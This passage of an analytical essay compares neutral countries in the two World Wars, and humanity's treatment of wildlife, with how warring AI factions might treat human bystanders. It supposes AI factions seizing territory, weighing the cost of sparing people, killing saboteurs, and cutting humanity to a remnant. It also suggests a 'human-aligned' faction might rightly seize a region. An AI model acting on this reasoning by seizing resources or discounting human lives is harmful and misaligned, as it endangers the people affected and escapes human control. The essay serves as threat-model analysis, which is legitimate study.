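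| Lost their territory to an occupier | **3:** Belgium and Luxembourg (1914), Albania (by 1916) | **11:** Denmark, Norway, Belgium, Netherlands and Luxembourg (1940), Greece and Yugoslavia (1941), to Germany and its allies; Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (1940), to the Soviet Union; Iceland (1940), to Britain |
| Total | 15 | 21 |

Some of these categories are rough. Greece joined the First World War only after Britain and France had landed troops there and forced out its king. Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945, too late to do any fighting.

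The share of neutral states that were occupied rose from a fifth in the First World War to just over half in the Second. Only Spain, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of both wars. Norway stayed out of the First World War but still lost about 2,000 sailors and half its merchant fleet, mostly to German submarines and mines.

### When invading a neutral pays

A belligerent deciding whether to invade a neutral has to compare several quantities, which can all be fractions of its own fighting strength. Let *g* be what it would gain by occupying the country, *t* what it can expect to get from the country through trade, and *c* what the invasion and occupation would use up. Its enemy might seize the country first, with probability *r*, and gain *h*. Between equal sides, a small percentage gain for the enemy does about as much harm as an equal percentage loss of one's own strength. Invasion therefore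 pays roughly when

*g* − *t* + *rh* > *c*

Suppose a neutral country provides 2% through trade, would yield 3% under occupation, and would take 2% to conquer. Invading it would be a mistake, because the 1% gain is less than the 2% that conquest takes. But if the enemy has a 50% chance of seizing the country and would gain 4% from it, invading also denies the enemy an expected 2%. The benefit of invading then rises to 3%, and invasion becomes worthwhile even though the neutral country has done nothing differently.

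A neutral state could improve its position by trading more, making itself harder to conquer, or convincing each side that the other would stay out, but it could not change its location.

### Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway

In 1914, Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its full army into the war. The quickest way around the French border fortresses was through Belgium. Prussia and the other great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by treaty in 1839. Germany offered to respect Belgium's independence and pay for any damage if it let the army through. Belgium refused, and German troops crossed the border on 4 August. They killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first few months.

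The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to parliament that day that the invasion was wrong. He pleaded necessity and promised that Germany would make amends once it had achieved its military aims. The jurist Hugo Grotius had allowed a similar excuse in the seventeenth century, when he wrote that belligerents should take nothing from those at peace except in extreme necessity, and should then restore its value. In a war between equals, either side can nearly always claim extreme necessity.

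An earlier German plan had sent troops through the southern Netherlands too. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1906, dropped that part because he wanted Germany to be able to import goods through neutral Dutch ports if Britain blockaded its own. He accepted that two German armies would have to squeeze through the narrow gap around Liège and capture its forts within days. The Netherlands escaped invasion because Germany valued its *t* more than the extra room to march. By 1940, Germany wanted Dutch airfields for its war with Britain and had less use for the ports. It invaded the Netherlands and Belgium on the same day, and the Dutch army surrendered within five days.

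Norway's position drew it into the war. German industry depended on iron ore from northern Sweden, and in winter, when ice closed the Swedish ports, the ore travelled through the Norwegian harbour of Narvik. Norway's coast also offered naval bases facing Britain. On 8 April 1940, British ships laid mines in Norwegian waters to stop the ore traffic, and British troops were ready to land if Germany responded. German forces were already at sea and invaded Norway the next day. They also took Denmark, partly to gain an airfield on the way to Norway.

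Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that this kind of fear makes buffer states, which lie between two rivals, especially likely to disappear. Each rival worries that the other will conquer the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. In the formula, *r* and *h* are large. Even a rival that would gain nothing from the country itself may invade to keep the other out.

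Rivals have sometimes overcome this problem. One example is the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, a case included in Menon and Snyder's *Buffer zones*. Soviet and Western troops withdrew from Austria, and it became neutral. But the occupying powers were at peace with one another and had taken ten years to agree, and neither side would have won a war by sending its troops back first.

### Defences and trade in Switzerland and Sweden

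Switzerland called up about 430,000 soldiers in 1939, a tenth of its population. After France fell, it concentrated much of its army in the Alps and prepared to blow up the railway tunnels that carried German coal to Italy. Germany drew up plans to invade but never carried them out.

Switzerland's defences must have raised *c*, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Belgium mobilised a larger army in 1940, about 600,000 men, and Germany defeated it in 18 days. By the time Germany was planning a Swiss campaign, it had beaten France and no longer needed a way round the French defences. The Swiss tunnels were also more useful to Germany intact.

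Trade raised *t*. In a later column for VoxEU, an economics website, Golson argues that the surviving neutrals made up for their military weakness with economic concessions. Switzerland sold machinery, metal goods and watches, and represented each side's diplomatic interests in enemy countries. It also let Germany build up a trade debt of nearly 10.7% of Swiss GDP by 1945. Sweden sold Germany iron ore and ball-bearings, and let German soldiers on leave make about two million rail trips across its territory between 1940 and 1943. At the same time, it allowed war materials to reach Britain illicitly.

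The economist Mancur Olson suggested in 1963 that no good is worth more than another at the margin in wartime, because a belligerent can find a substitute for whatever it lacks. Golson's best evidence against this is Swedish steel. Ball-bearings that Britain and Germany made from their own materials failed much more often than those made from Swedish steel, and the failures grounded many British aircraft when Britain badly needed them.

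The neutrals often promised more than they delivered. Spain promised Germany 100,000 workers but sent fewer than 10,000. Switzerland promised thousands but let only 1,800 go. Eric Golson thinks the promises still helped dissuade Germany from invading. Even small numbers of workers could matter locally. Swiss workers made up more than 20% of the metalworkers in a ten-kilometre zone on the German side of the border, according to a summary of Golson's research on the University of Surrey's *Professor Eric Golson* page.

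Private transfers from neutral countries to the belligerents were small compared with a war economy, usually worth 0.1–0.5% of GDP a year between 1940 and 1944. Swedish transfers to Britain averaged 0.8%, and Portuguese transfers averaged 1.1% from 1941. The belligerents also paid for much of what they got. Golson found that Spain, Sweden and Switzerland all ran a surplus with every belligerent he studied, and in several cases made the belligerent settle its deficit in gold.

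These figures explain how the surviving neutrals bargained for their independence, but they are weaker evidence that the bargaining worked. Golson's thesis covers three countries, none of which Germany invaded. Denmark sold Germany butter and bacon, and Belgium and the Netherlands were also major trading partners, yet Germany occupied all three. Being useful protects a country only if an invader would get less by occupying it. Germany kept getting Danish food after the invasion, so peaceful trade had given Denmark little protection.

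### Bargaining with both sides

Both sides competed for the cooperation of Spain, Portugal and Turkey. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, owed Germany for its help in the Spanish Civil War and considered joining its side in 1940. He asked for French colonies, food, fuel and weapons, which was more than Hitler would give. Britain's navy could block the wheat and oil that Spain needed from overseas, so joining Germany might have starved the country.

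Spain and Portugal sold wolfram, an ore of tungsten, which is used to harden tools and armour-piercing shells. The Allies bought large amounts of Spanish wolfram mainly to keep it from Germany. Portugal let Britain postpone payment for its purchases, and by the end of the war Britain owed Portugal the equivalent of 28.6% of Portuguese GDP. Turkey sold chrome ore to both sides and signed treaties with both.

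As Germany weakened, neutral states gave it less and gave the Allies more. In 1943, Sweden stopped most German troops from crossing its territory, and Portugal let Britain use bases in the Azores. The next year, Turkey stopped selling chrome to Germany, and Spain sharply reduced its wolfram exports after the United States cut off its oil supply. Each country adjusted its concessions according to what the stronger side could do to it. To do this, a government had to be able to judge the course of the war and still have something to offer.

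### Iceland and Iran

Britain said it was fighting for the rights of small countries, but this did not always protect them. In December 1939, Winston Churchill argued for action in Norwegian waters, writing that "small nations must not tie our hands" when Britain was fighting for their freedom.

Iceland had about 120,000 people and no army. After Germany took Denmark, Britain feared that the Germans would use Iceland as a base against Atlantic shipping. Iceland turned down an invitation to join the Allies, so 746 British marines landed in Reykjavik on 10 May 1940. Iceland's government protested, and Britain promised compensation and a withdrawal after the war. Most Icelanders were unharmed by the occupation and were better off after it.

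Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran on 25 August 1941 to secure its oil and open a supply route to the Soviet army. Eleven days earlier, Britain and the United States had issued the Atlantic Charter, which upheld the right of all peoples to choose their own government. The shah appealed to President Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt did not intervene, and the shah abdicated in September. Allied armies then took over much of the transport that Iranian cities relied on for food. Severe shortages and typhus followed, and nobody has a reliable count of the deaths.

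A human-aligned AI faction might treat bystanders either way. It could decide that protecting humanity required seizing a region before its enemy did, and it might be right. The people there would then depend on whatever transport and power it left them.

### What the statistics add

Half the countries on a world map of 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's book *State Death*. Her earlier study, from 2004, found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, after controlling for power and alliances. It found a tenuous relationship between power and survival, which fits Belgium's defeat despite its large army.

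Other researchers have questioned whether being a buffer itself causes state death. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death. Buffer states might therefore die because rivals dispute the land between them. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tested both explanations on a broader set of political units and found strong support for the danger of being a buffer, but none for territorial disagreements as the underlying cause. Buffer states were also more likely to lose wars, which accounts for part of the danger. Two tests have supported the buffer explanation, but the two later studies defined a state differently, so the question may not be settled.

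Fazal also found that states almost stopped disappearing through conquest and occupation after 1945, which she attributes partly to changing norms about conquest. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes a new book that qualifies this finding, since states have kept seizing small pieces of territory.

None of these studies measures whether a country's people survived. Denmark lost control of its affairs under occupation, but relatively few Danes died. Many people went hungry in Iran, which remained a state throughout.

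### Food through the British blockade

Belligerents twice let large amounts of food through to people under enemy occupation. Belgium imported about three-quarters of its grain before 1914. After Germany invaded, the British blockade cut off imports and the German army took local supplies. Germany said Britain was responsible for any famine, and Britain said an occupier had to feed the people it ruled. By October, Brussels had only a few days' flour left.

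Herbert Hoover, an American mining engineer, organised the Commission for Relief in Belgium that month. It had to persuade Britain to let ships through and Germany to leave the food alone. Churchill and other ministers objected that feeding Belgians would relieve Germany of the burden of doing so. But Britain had gone to war partly over Belgium, and both sides wanted the goodwill of the United States, then the strongest neutral. Germany also did not want hungry crowds behind its front line. It promised not to requisition imported food and later extended the promise to much of the Belgian harvest.

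By 1919, the commission had delivered about five million tonnes of supplies and fed more than nine million people in Belgium and northern France. Relief began early enough to prevent mass starvation. It cost close to $900 million. Charity provided about $50 million of that, and the American, French and British governments lent or gave around $700 million. When the United States entered the war in 1917, Dutch and Spanish delegates replaced the Americans in Belgium, because Germany would still accept neutrals.

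The Allies spent about $126 billion on the war, by a common estimate, so their governments put a little over half a percent of that into relief. If an AI faction gave up the same share of its strength in an even war, its chance of victory would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. That is a tenth of what it would lose by holding its industry back for a month, if that industry doubles every year. The Belgian case shows that a government under great pressure can accept the smaller loss for people it cares about.

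In Greece, help came much later. Germany and its allies occupied the country in the spring of 1941 and seized food, while the British blockade stopped the grain imports that the cities depended on. That winter, as many as 300 people a day died in Athens and Piraeus. The famine killed perhaps 40,000 people there in its first year, and estimates for the whole country go as high as about 300,000.

Britain at first allowed only a Turkish ship, the *Kurtuluş*, which carried less than 7,000 tonnes before it sank in January 1942. Pressure from the Greek government in exile, Greek Americans and American officials, along with reports of the starvation, then persuaded Britain to relax the blockade. Regular shipments began at the end of August, about 16 months after the invasion. Canada gave 15,000 tonnes of wheat a month, Sweden supplied the ships, and American public and private money paid for much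 of the rest. Swedish and Swiss officials supervised distribution with the Red Cross. The wheat was enough to give 200 grams a day to 2.5 million of the country's about seven million people.

These were exceptions. Talks on a similar scheme for Poland failed in the First World War because Britain and Germany could not agree on who would get the Polish harvest. In the Second World War, Britain refused Hoover's proposals to feed Belgium, Poland and other occupied countries.

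### Humans as neutrals

Most humans would be poorly placed to survive as these neutrals did. People near chip factories, ports and power stations would be in Belgium's position as long as both AI factions depended on Earth. People in cloudy mountains with no useful ores would be better placed and might never see a machine. But even the most remote village would suffer if the factions' industry overheated the planet, a danger no neutral faced in either war.

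Being useful would protect some people for a while. A chip engineer, for example, might be as hard to replace as Swedish steel was. As AIs learned to make substitutes, Olson's argument would become more convincing, and *t* would fall to zero for almost everyone. Owning an ore deposit would not help people if the faction could mine it without them, whereas an invader of Sweden would still have needed Swedish miners.

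Armed resistance would also lose its value quickly. Suppose people could destroy plants worth 1% of a faction's industry, as the Swiss could have destroyed their tunnels. If its industry doubled every year, the faction could replace the plants with about five days of growth, unless they made something whose supply limited its whole war effort. In an even war, the damage would lower the faction's chance of victory by half a percentage point, so it might leave the saboteurs alone for a time. It might also kill them before they could act.

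Conquest by machines could be far worse for a neutral country's people than the conquests of 1940 were. Eight of the 11 countries that lost their territory in the Second World War were independent again by 1945, and most of their people had survived, though the occupiers murdered most of the Jews in several of them. Germany wanted workers and food from the countries it held in western Europe, whereas a faction with automated factories might want only the land, not the inhabitants' labor.

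Outside sympathy might do more for human bystanders in an AI war than it did for Belgians and Greeks. Britain worried that Germany would seize relief food or save what it had been spending to feed the people it ruled. An indifferent AI faction would have no use for food and would not have been feeding anyone, so a human-aligned enemy could send food without strengthening it. The indifferent faction would still have to let the shipments in and leave people somewhere to live. Germany cooperated because it feared unrest and wanted American goodwill. An AI faction might cooperate only if it were paid directly or if a third power were too strong to offend.

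## How humans treat wildlife in war and industry

Humans are far stronger than wild animals and are mostly indifferent to them but slightly kind. Wild animals also seldom have anything to trade, whereas even the weakest neutral countries in 1940 had ore, harbours or workers that a belligerent wanted. The way humans treat wildlife could therefore be a guide to how an AI faction with the same attitude would treat human bystanders. Christiano and Soares have both used this comparison, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

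### Cows and horses

Christiano uses cows as an example of human kindness to weaker creatures. People kill cows for something they value, such as food, but he thinks they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. An equally kind AI would leave people alone if killing them gained it only a billionth of what it owned.

Soares uses horses to make the opposite point. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about three million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Soares says the horses that remain are alive because some people like them. He thinks cattle numbers might collapse too once laboratories can grow meat.

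The example of horses partly supports both men's views. Affection alone has been enough for people to keep millions of them, and the American herd has since recovered to around seven million. If an AI faction reduced humanity by the same proportion as the horse population fell, just under a billion people would be left at the low point. Much of the decline in horses was gentle, because owners bred fewer foals, though many horses went to slaughter. A faction that wanted farmland quickly would not wait for a generation of people to die of old age.

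### The peacetime record

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Wild mammals weigh only about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the lead researchers work.

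Wild mammals make up about 5% of the world's mammals by weight, people 36%, and livestock and pets 59%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs weigh as much as all its wild land mammals. People bred dogs from wolves to suit themselves, and Soares fears an AI would do something similar to humanity.

The modern estimate for wild mammals could be wrong by a few percentage points, but Our World in Data is confident that the share is far below 10%. Estimates for the distant past are much less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the media and campaigners have largely ignored this uncertainty.

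Extinctions have been less dramatic. *Circling the drain* counts slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species that have died out completely or in the wild over the past 520 years. Biologists have described about 70,000 vertebrate species, so humanity has lost around 1% of them, at a rate of

700 ÷ (70,000 × 520) ≈ 19 per million species per year

A common estimate of the natural rate for mammals is about two. The true rate is probably higher than 19, because nobody has checked on many of the species.

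Governments now protect about 17% of the world's land and somewhat less than a tenth of the sea. They have mostly chosen land that few people wanted. In a 2009 study of 147 countries, Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that protected areas tended to be high, steep and far from roads and cities.

The world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving nature in 2019, according to *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and its partners. That was about 0.15% of world output. Christiano considers one millionth a safe minimum for the share people would spend on weaker creatures, and the conservation share was 1,500 times that. Some of the money pays for clean water and healthy fisheries, so not all of it is spent out of kindness. Governments also spent two to four times as much on subsidies that damage nature as the world spent on conserving it.

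Christiano therefore seems right about how much people will give up to spare wildlife, but that amount has not been enough to prevent the losses. Crops and pasture cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and leaving that land to wild animals would have meant giving up most of the world's food. Sparing wildlife would have taken tens of percent of people's resources, far more than the fraction of one percent they were willing to give up.

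An AI power would face a similar choice early in its expansion, when keeping Earth habitable would take most of the energy within its reach. Once it had most of the Sun's output, it would probably treat any surviving people better than humans have treated wild mammals.

### Species and individuals

About 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, but their total weight has fallen by about 70%, so a count of extinct species leaves out almost all of the loss. Whalers alone killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century.

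*Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (Daskin and Pringle, 2022) describes a similar gap in Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park, where the number of large plant-eating mammals fell by more than 90% during the civil war of 1977–92, though their populations survived.

| Animals | Species lost | Decline in the animals | The same decline among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine mammals since the 1850s | About 2% | About 70% by weight | 5.6 billion |
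| American horses and mules, 1915–1960 | None | About 88% | 7 billion |
| Large herbivores in Gorongosa, 1977–92 | None | More than 90% | More than 7.2 billion |

The figure for marine mammals overstates the number of animals lost, because whalers went after the largest first. Even so, sparing a species is a far weaker standard than sparing its members. Conservation biologists have an old rule of thumb that about 500 breeding animals are enough to maintain a species' genetic variety. By that rule, a faction that promised only to preserve humanity could keep its promise by saving 500 people, or about one in 16 million. Farming is an even starker case, since people kill more than 70 billion chickens a year and the species is in no danger.

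Conservation laws mostly aim at the weaker standard. *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), an article for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, reports that only 32 of the roughly 1,700 species listed under the US Endangered Species Act since 1973 have gone extinct. It credits much of this success to the law's protection of habitat. The act makes it illegal to "harm" a listed animal, and the government used to count destroying its habitat as harm. The Trump administration has reinterpreted the word to exclude habitat, so shooting the last fish in a pond would break the rule but filling in the pond would not. The laws of war leave much the same gap for civilians who lose their farmland to industry.

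### War in African reserves

Ecologists used to disagree about whether war was good or bad for wildlife overall. Fighting puts guns in hungry people's hands, but it also drives out farmers and loggers. Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle tried to settle the question for large plant-eating mammals, such as elephants, hippos and antelopes, in African reserves. They gathered records of 253 populations of 36 species from nearly 500 sources, according to *The ecological costs of war* (2018), Princeton University's account of the research. The records covered 126 reserves in 19 countries from 1946 to 2010, and 71% of the reserves saw conflict in that time.

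The researchers then compared each population's growth or decline with how often there was fighting nearby. In peacetime, populations were stable on average. One year of conflict every two to five decades was enough to push them into decline, and in the reserves with the most frequent conflict nearly every population shrank. The frequency of conflict predicted the trend better than any other factor the researchers tested.

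Daskin and Pringle reported in *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (2018) that the number of people killed in the fighting had no significant effect on wildlife populations. Neither did drought, the size of the reserve or various measures of development and governance. This suggests that the battles themselves did much less damage than what came with them. Daskin and Pringle blame hunting for meat, the ivory trade and the collapse of law enforcement, often with soldiers and officials taking part. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, anti-poaching patrols in Garamba National Park broke down during the wars of the 1990s, and the last wild population of northern white rhinos disappeared. Two females survive in captivity in Kenya.

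The study cannot prove that war caused the declines, since the same troubled places might have lost their animals anyway. But later research also links conflict to losses of wildlife and habitat. One global analysis found that the ranges of about 80% of land mammal and bird species overlapped with a conflict between 1989 and 2018, and that threatened species tended to decline where there was overlap. Another found that tropical forests disappeared two to four times as fast in areas with conflict between 1992 and 2015, though it did not account for differences in population density or ease of access.

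Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Charlie Russell and colleagues had fitted satellite trackers to greater spotted eagles that migrate through the country. In the spring of 2022, just after the invasion, the eagles flew about 85 kilometres farther than before to avoid the fighting. Only six of 19 stopped in Ukraine to rest, compared with 18 of 20 in earlier years. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 did more lasting harm. It drained one of Europe's largest reservoirs and exposed mud containing about 83,000 tonnes of heavy metals, according to a 2025 study by Oleksandra Shumilova and colleagues. Young willows and poplars soon covered much of the mud.

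The main cause of the African wildlife declines was hunting for meat and ivory, and machine soldiers would not have these reasons to kill human bystanders. The breakdown of protection is more relevant, because a city's residents depend on its water supply and hospitals much as elephants depended on a few armed rangers.

Wildlife populations in the African reserves rarely fell too far to recover, and Gorongosa's herds have grown back since the war. Its lions and other large predators needed more help, including years of snare removal and animals brought from elsewhere. Humanity might also recover from a 90% loss, but that would not help the seven billion people who had died.

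### Refuges without people

War has also protected animals by keeping people away. The Korean Demilitarized Zone, a strip about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide, has separated the two Koreas since 1953. It now shelters white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and Amur gorals, a goat-antelope.

During the Second World War, mines and submarines made the North Sea dangerous, and navies took over many of the trawlers. In 2010, Doug Beare and colleagues reconstructed wartime fish stocks and found that the numbers of older cod, haddock and whiting had risen while fishing was reduced. Fishermen made excellent catches after the war, but the extra fish did not last long.

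Some fighters have protected habitat for their own purposes. During Colombia's civil conflict, militias ordered people to leave up to 30% of the forest standing because the trees hid camps, coca fields and smuggling routes. After the peace agreement, fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600% between 2017 and 2018. Daskin and Pringle still think the conflict reduced Colombia's forests overall.

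Animals survived in these refuges because war kept out people, their greatest threat, and this didn't require anyone to care about wildlife. In a war between AI factions, the greatest danger to human bystanders might be industry, so they could benefit from a contested strip of land where neither side dared to build. The factions' weapons would have to ignore people, just as landmines in Korea mostly don't go off when cranes step on them.

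Few people would fit into such a refuge, however. The Korean zone covers less than half a percent of the peninsula, and it exists because of an armistice under which two armies watch each other without fighting. If one AI faction won outright, it could immediately build in the empty strip, just as the trawlers went back to the North Sea.

### Sonar, oil and endangered whales

Laws to protect animals often exempt the military. In 2000, 17 whales and dolphins stranded in the Bahamas after a US Navy exercise, and government investigators concluded that sonar was the likely cause. When the Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California, the Natural Resources Defense Council sued. In its assessment, the Navy predicted that the exercises would disturb marine mammals about 170,000 times, in most cases temporarily.

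In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted two of the six precautions that a lower court had ordered for the Navy's sonar training. The Navy had challenged these two, which required it to switch off its sonar if a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce the power in certain sea conditions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that even if the whales would suffer irreparable harm, the need for realistic training against submarines plainly outweighed it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that the Navy had gone ahead without first completing the full environmental study the law required. The Court deferred to the Navy's judgment about a future war, although no submarine was threatening the fleet at the time.

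The Endangered Species Act normally forbids federal agencies to approve a project that would jeopardise a protected species, whatever the project's benefits, unless a committee of senior officials grants an exemption. The committee, nicknamed the God Squad, had met only three times in 50 years, and only one exemption had taken effect, according to KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026). In 1979, the committee unanimously refused to exempt a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, but Congress then passed a law to complete the dam.

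On 31 March 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, the Endangered Species Committee granted all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico an exemption under the Endangered Species Act. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, had invoked a national-security clause under which the committee had never met before, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* explains. The clause says the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that none of the usual standards applied, so it did not have to weigh the benefits of drilling against the danger to any species.

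Rice's whale is the animal in most danger. About 50 are left, all in the Gulf. In 2025, the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that collisions with the oil industry's ships were jeopardising the species. It told the industry to slow its boats in the whales' core habitat, according to WUSF's *Trump administration removes protections for endangered species in the Gulf* (2026).

CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* reports that Hegseth told the committee that disruptions to Gulf oil production helped America's adversaries. This is a small example of the argument from war. But according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, Hegseth acknowledged that companies were still drilling, and based his finding on the risk that a lawsuit would cancel the federal approvals and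 stop production. A shutdown of the whole Gulf would certainly have been more serious than a few slower boats, but he chose to remove the protection without waiting to see whether a court would order a shutdown.

Under the order, existing precautions for the whales are to continue, but the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program finds it unclear how anyone could enforce them under the act. Oil and gas interests have asked a federal appeals court to decide whether the committee can attach such conditions, and a hearing is set for 6 January 2027, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026).

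Farah's *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (2026) reports that in June a judge dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 wildlife analysis because the exemption had made the case moot. In November, a federal court in Washington dismissed three lawsuits against the exemption itself within eight days, ruling that only appeals courts could hear them. RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reports that the exemption remains in effect. None of these rulings decided whether the security finding was justified.

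### Where the comparison breaks down

People have some advantages that whales lack. Whales cannot understand a warning that a ship is coming, but a faction could tell a city's residents to leave before it bombed a factory. People can also say what they want, make offers and, while a faction is still weak, refuse to work for it. These advantages shrink as the faction grows stronger. But people are also more of a threat to a faction than whales are to a navy, because people could build a rival force. Humans have been much less tolerant of animals that threaten them, such as wolves, than of harmless ones.

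People train AI systems and could make them much kinder to people than people are to wildlife, whereas animals did not make humans. But human sympathy for animals may have causes that an AI would not share. People respond to large eyes, fur and helpless young, and conservation charities raise money more easily with pandas than with beetles. People also need insects to pollinate their crops. An AI faction might not feel the same attraction to animals, and it would have no crops that needed pollinating.

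Humans ignore many species that live where people have little use for the space, and have never tried to exterminate plankton or jellyfish. Some optimists find this reassuring, and argue that greater power makes it easier to avoid other creatures as well as to destroy them. The argument is weaker for species that live on good farmland, and humans would be in the same position as those species for as long as the factions wanted Earth's surface.

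The history of whaling may be a better guide than any general rule about stronger and weaker species. Petroleum and vegetable oils replaced most uses of whale oil, and countries agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling once few of them had much to lose. By then, whalers had reduced the Antarctic blue whale from more than 200,000 to a few hundred, but enough remained for the species to benefit from the agreement. Total marine mammal numbers have recovered moderately in recent decades. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that grew to about eight metres, died out long before the agreement. Europeans first described it in 1741, and hunters had killed the last one for meat by about 1768.
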